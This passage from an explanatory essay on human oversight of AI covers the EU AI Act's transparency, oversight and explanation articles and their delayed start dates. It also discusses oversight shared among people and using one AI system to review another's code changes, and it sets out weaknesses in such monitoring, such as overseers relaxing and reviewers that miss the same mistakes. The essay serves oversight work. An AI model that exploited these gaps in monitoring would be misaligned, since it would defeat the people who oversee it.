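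Mira must also meet Sterz and colleagues' other conditions. If her manager praises her for approving many changes, she may find it hard to reject one, even though the program has a reject button. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly instead of examining them.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) includes rules about what overseers of "high-risk" systems should be able to understand. A system can be high-risk because of its use, as listed in the Act's Annex III, or because it is part of a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The Act calls the organisation that develops a system its *provider* and the organisation that uses it the *deployer*.

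Article 13, as reproduced in RGPD's *Transparency and provision of information to deployers*, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system must also come with clear, correct and complete instructions that deployers can understand. Transparency therefore depends on who needs to understand the system and for what purpose, much as it does in Zednik's account of roles.

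Article 14 concerns the people whom the deployer assigns to oversight. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, the provider must supply the system in such a way that, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people can:

- properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated outputs
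- correctly interpret its output
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop

Overseers therefore don't have to understand how a system works inside. A radiologist could satisfy the rule about limitations by knowing that a tool often misses small haemorrhages, even if nobody knows why. This standard is probably realistic for neural networks. But the list doesn't directly require overseers to be able to find out what determined an output, so they might meet every item and still be unable to judge whether the output was based on good reasons.

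Sterz and colleagues find most of their own conditions in Article 14, but fitting intentions have little direct equivalent there. They also criticise the article for mixing very specific requirements, such as a stop button, with vague ones, such as understanding limitations. The article mentions only the system's output, but an overseer may also need to understand its input, as in Zednik's example of a teller who entered a date of birth in the wrong format.

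Article 86, as reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, gives people affected by certain decisions the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. How much this helps them contest a decision depends on what counts as a main element. If a bank may answer that the main element was a high risk score, the applicant won't learn that two missed payments raised it.

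As of December 2026, Articles 13 and 14 do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law from July, sets two starting dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use (Annex III)
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk as part of regulated products (Annex I)

Most systems already on the market when the rules start to apply will have to follow them only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The amendment also weakens a general duty that would have helped overseers. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

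One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which are supposed to turn phrases like "properly understand" into something a company can test. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one of the requested standards for high-risk systems had appeared by the time of the update, on quality management. The others were still in development.

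### Spreading understanding over a group

Nobody has to do all of this alone. Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct individual reports, developers might watch for a gradual decline in accuracy, and a compliance officer might check that the hospital follows the law. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a system can be under meaningful human control even if only some of the people involved meet the conditions.

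But when knowledge is divided among several people, none of them may draw the right conclusion, as with the doctor and the engineer who each know half of what is wrong with the pneumonia model. For a group to understand a system in a useful sense, its members must pass information on, and someone must have the job of putting it together. The specialists who checked an AI's marking for Faas and colleagues wanted a clear description of their role and a way to exchange views with other overseers. Such exchanges take time, so they help more with a slow decline in accuracy than with a robot arm that is about to hit someone.

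People can also become less careful when they share oversight with others. Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring example and found a risk that two official overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. Suppose one careful overseer misses 10 per cent of errors. If two equally careful overseers work independently, only 1 per cent of errors will get past both (0.1 × 0.1). But if each relaxes because the other is there, and misses 30 per cent, 9 per cent will get past both (0.3 × 0.3), hardly better than with one careful overseer. If they also tend to miss the same errors, even more will get through.

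When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before the deployer acts on it. Separate checks matter because a second checker who sees that a colleague has already agreed may not look very hard. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match could be especially harmful in those areas.

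### Borrowing understanding from tools and other AI systems

Software can also help people oversee a system. aai-institute's *Human Oversight*, a guide for engineers, matches kinds of software with the requirements of Article 14. For instance, explanation methods can help people interpret outputs, and automatic monitoring can show that a system is getting worse. If a monitor shows that the haemorrhage tool's accuracy has fallen from 95 to 90 per cent, the hospital will still need someone to find out why.

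Whether an overseer gains any understanding from another AI system depends on what that system provides. Suppose Mira asks a second AI system to review the payment change. If it returns only "this change is unsafe", she has to rely on the reviewer's record to decide whether to accept that verdict. If it explains that patients may pay twice when a reply gets lost, and supplies a test that shows this happening, she can run the test and read the relevant lines. She then understands the problem herself and doesn't need to know how the reviewer found it.

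A demonstration is less useful for showing that a change is safe. A failed test proves there is a mistake, but no single test can show that 40,000 lines contain none. Mira could ask for a formal proof of some property, such as that no booking leads to more than one payment. She would have to rely on the reviewer for everything she hasn't stated precisely. The reviewer may miss the same mistakes as the agent, particularly if both come from the same company or learned from similar code.

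Wood and Rebera accept that one machine may sometimes oversee another, since machines don't get tired or distracted. But they argue that this loses people's ability to respond to features of a situation that nobody can put into rules. If that ability could be written down, they say, developers could build it into the system. The argument is weaker than it looks, because networks can learn from examples what nobody has written down as rules, such as how to recognise a horse. Wood and Rebera's other point, that people can take moral responsibility and machines can't, doesn't depend on whether machines have good judgement.

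They also think that people with good character and practical judgement can use opaque systems responsibly if they have "minimal sufficient knowledge" of what the systems do. Good judgement would help Mira decide when to be suspicious, but she would still need to know that the reference numbers change with each attempt. Without that fact, even a wise maintainer could easily approve the payment change.

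Relying on AI can also erode the skills that overseers need. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who practise a task less often may lose the expertise to supervise it. If Mira reads only an AI reviewer's summaries for two years, she may no longer think of lost replies when the reviewer doesn't mention them. Her team could have her review some changes before she sees the AI's report, then compare her findings with it. This would keep her in practice and help the team learn which mistakes the AI tends to miss.
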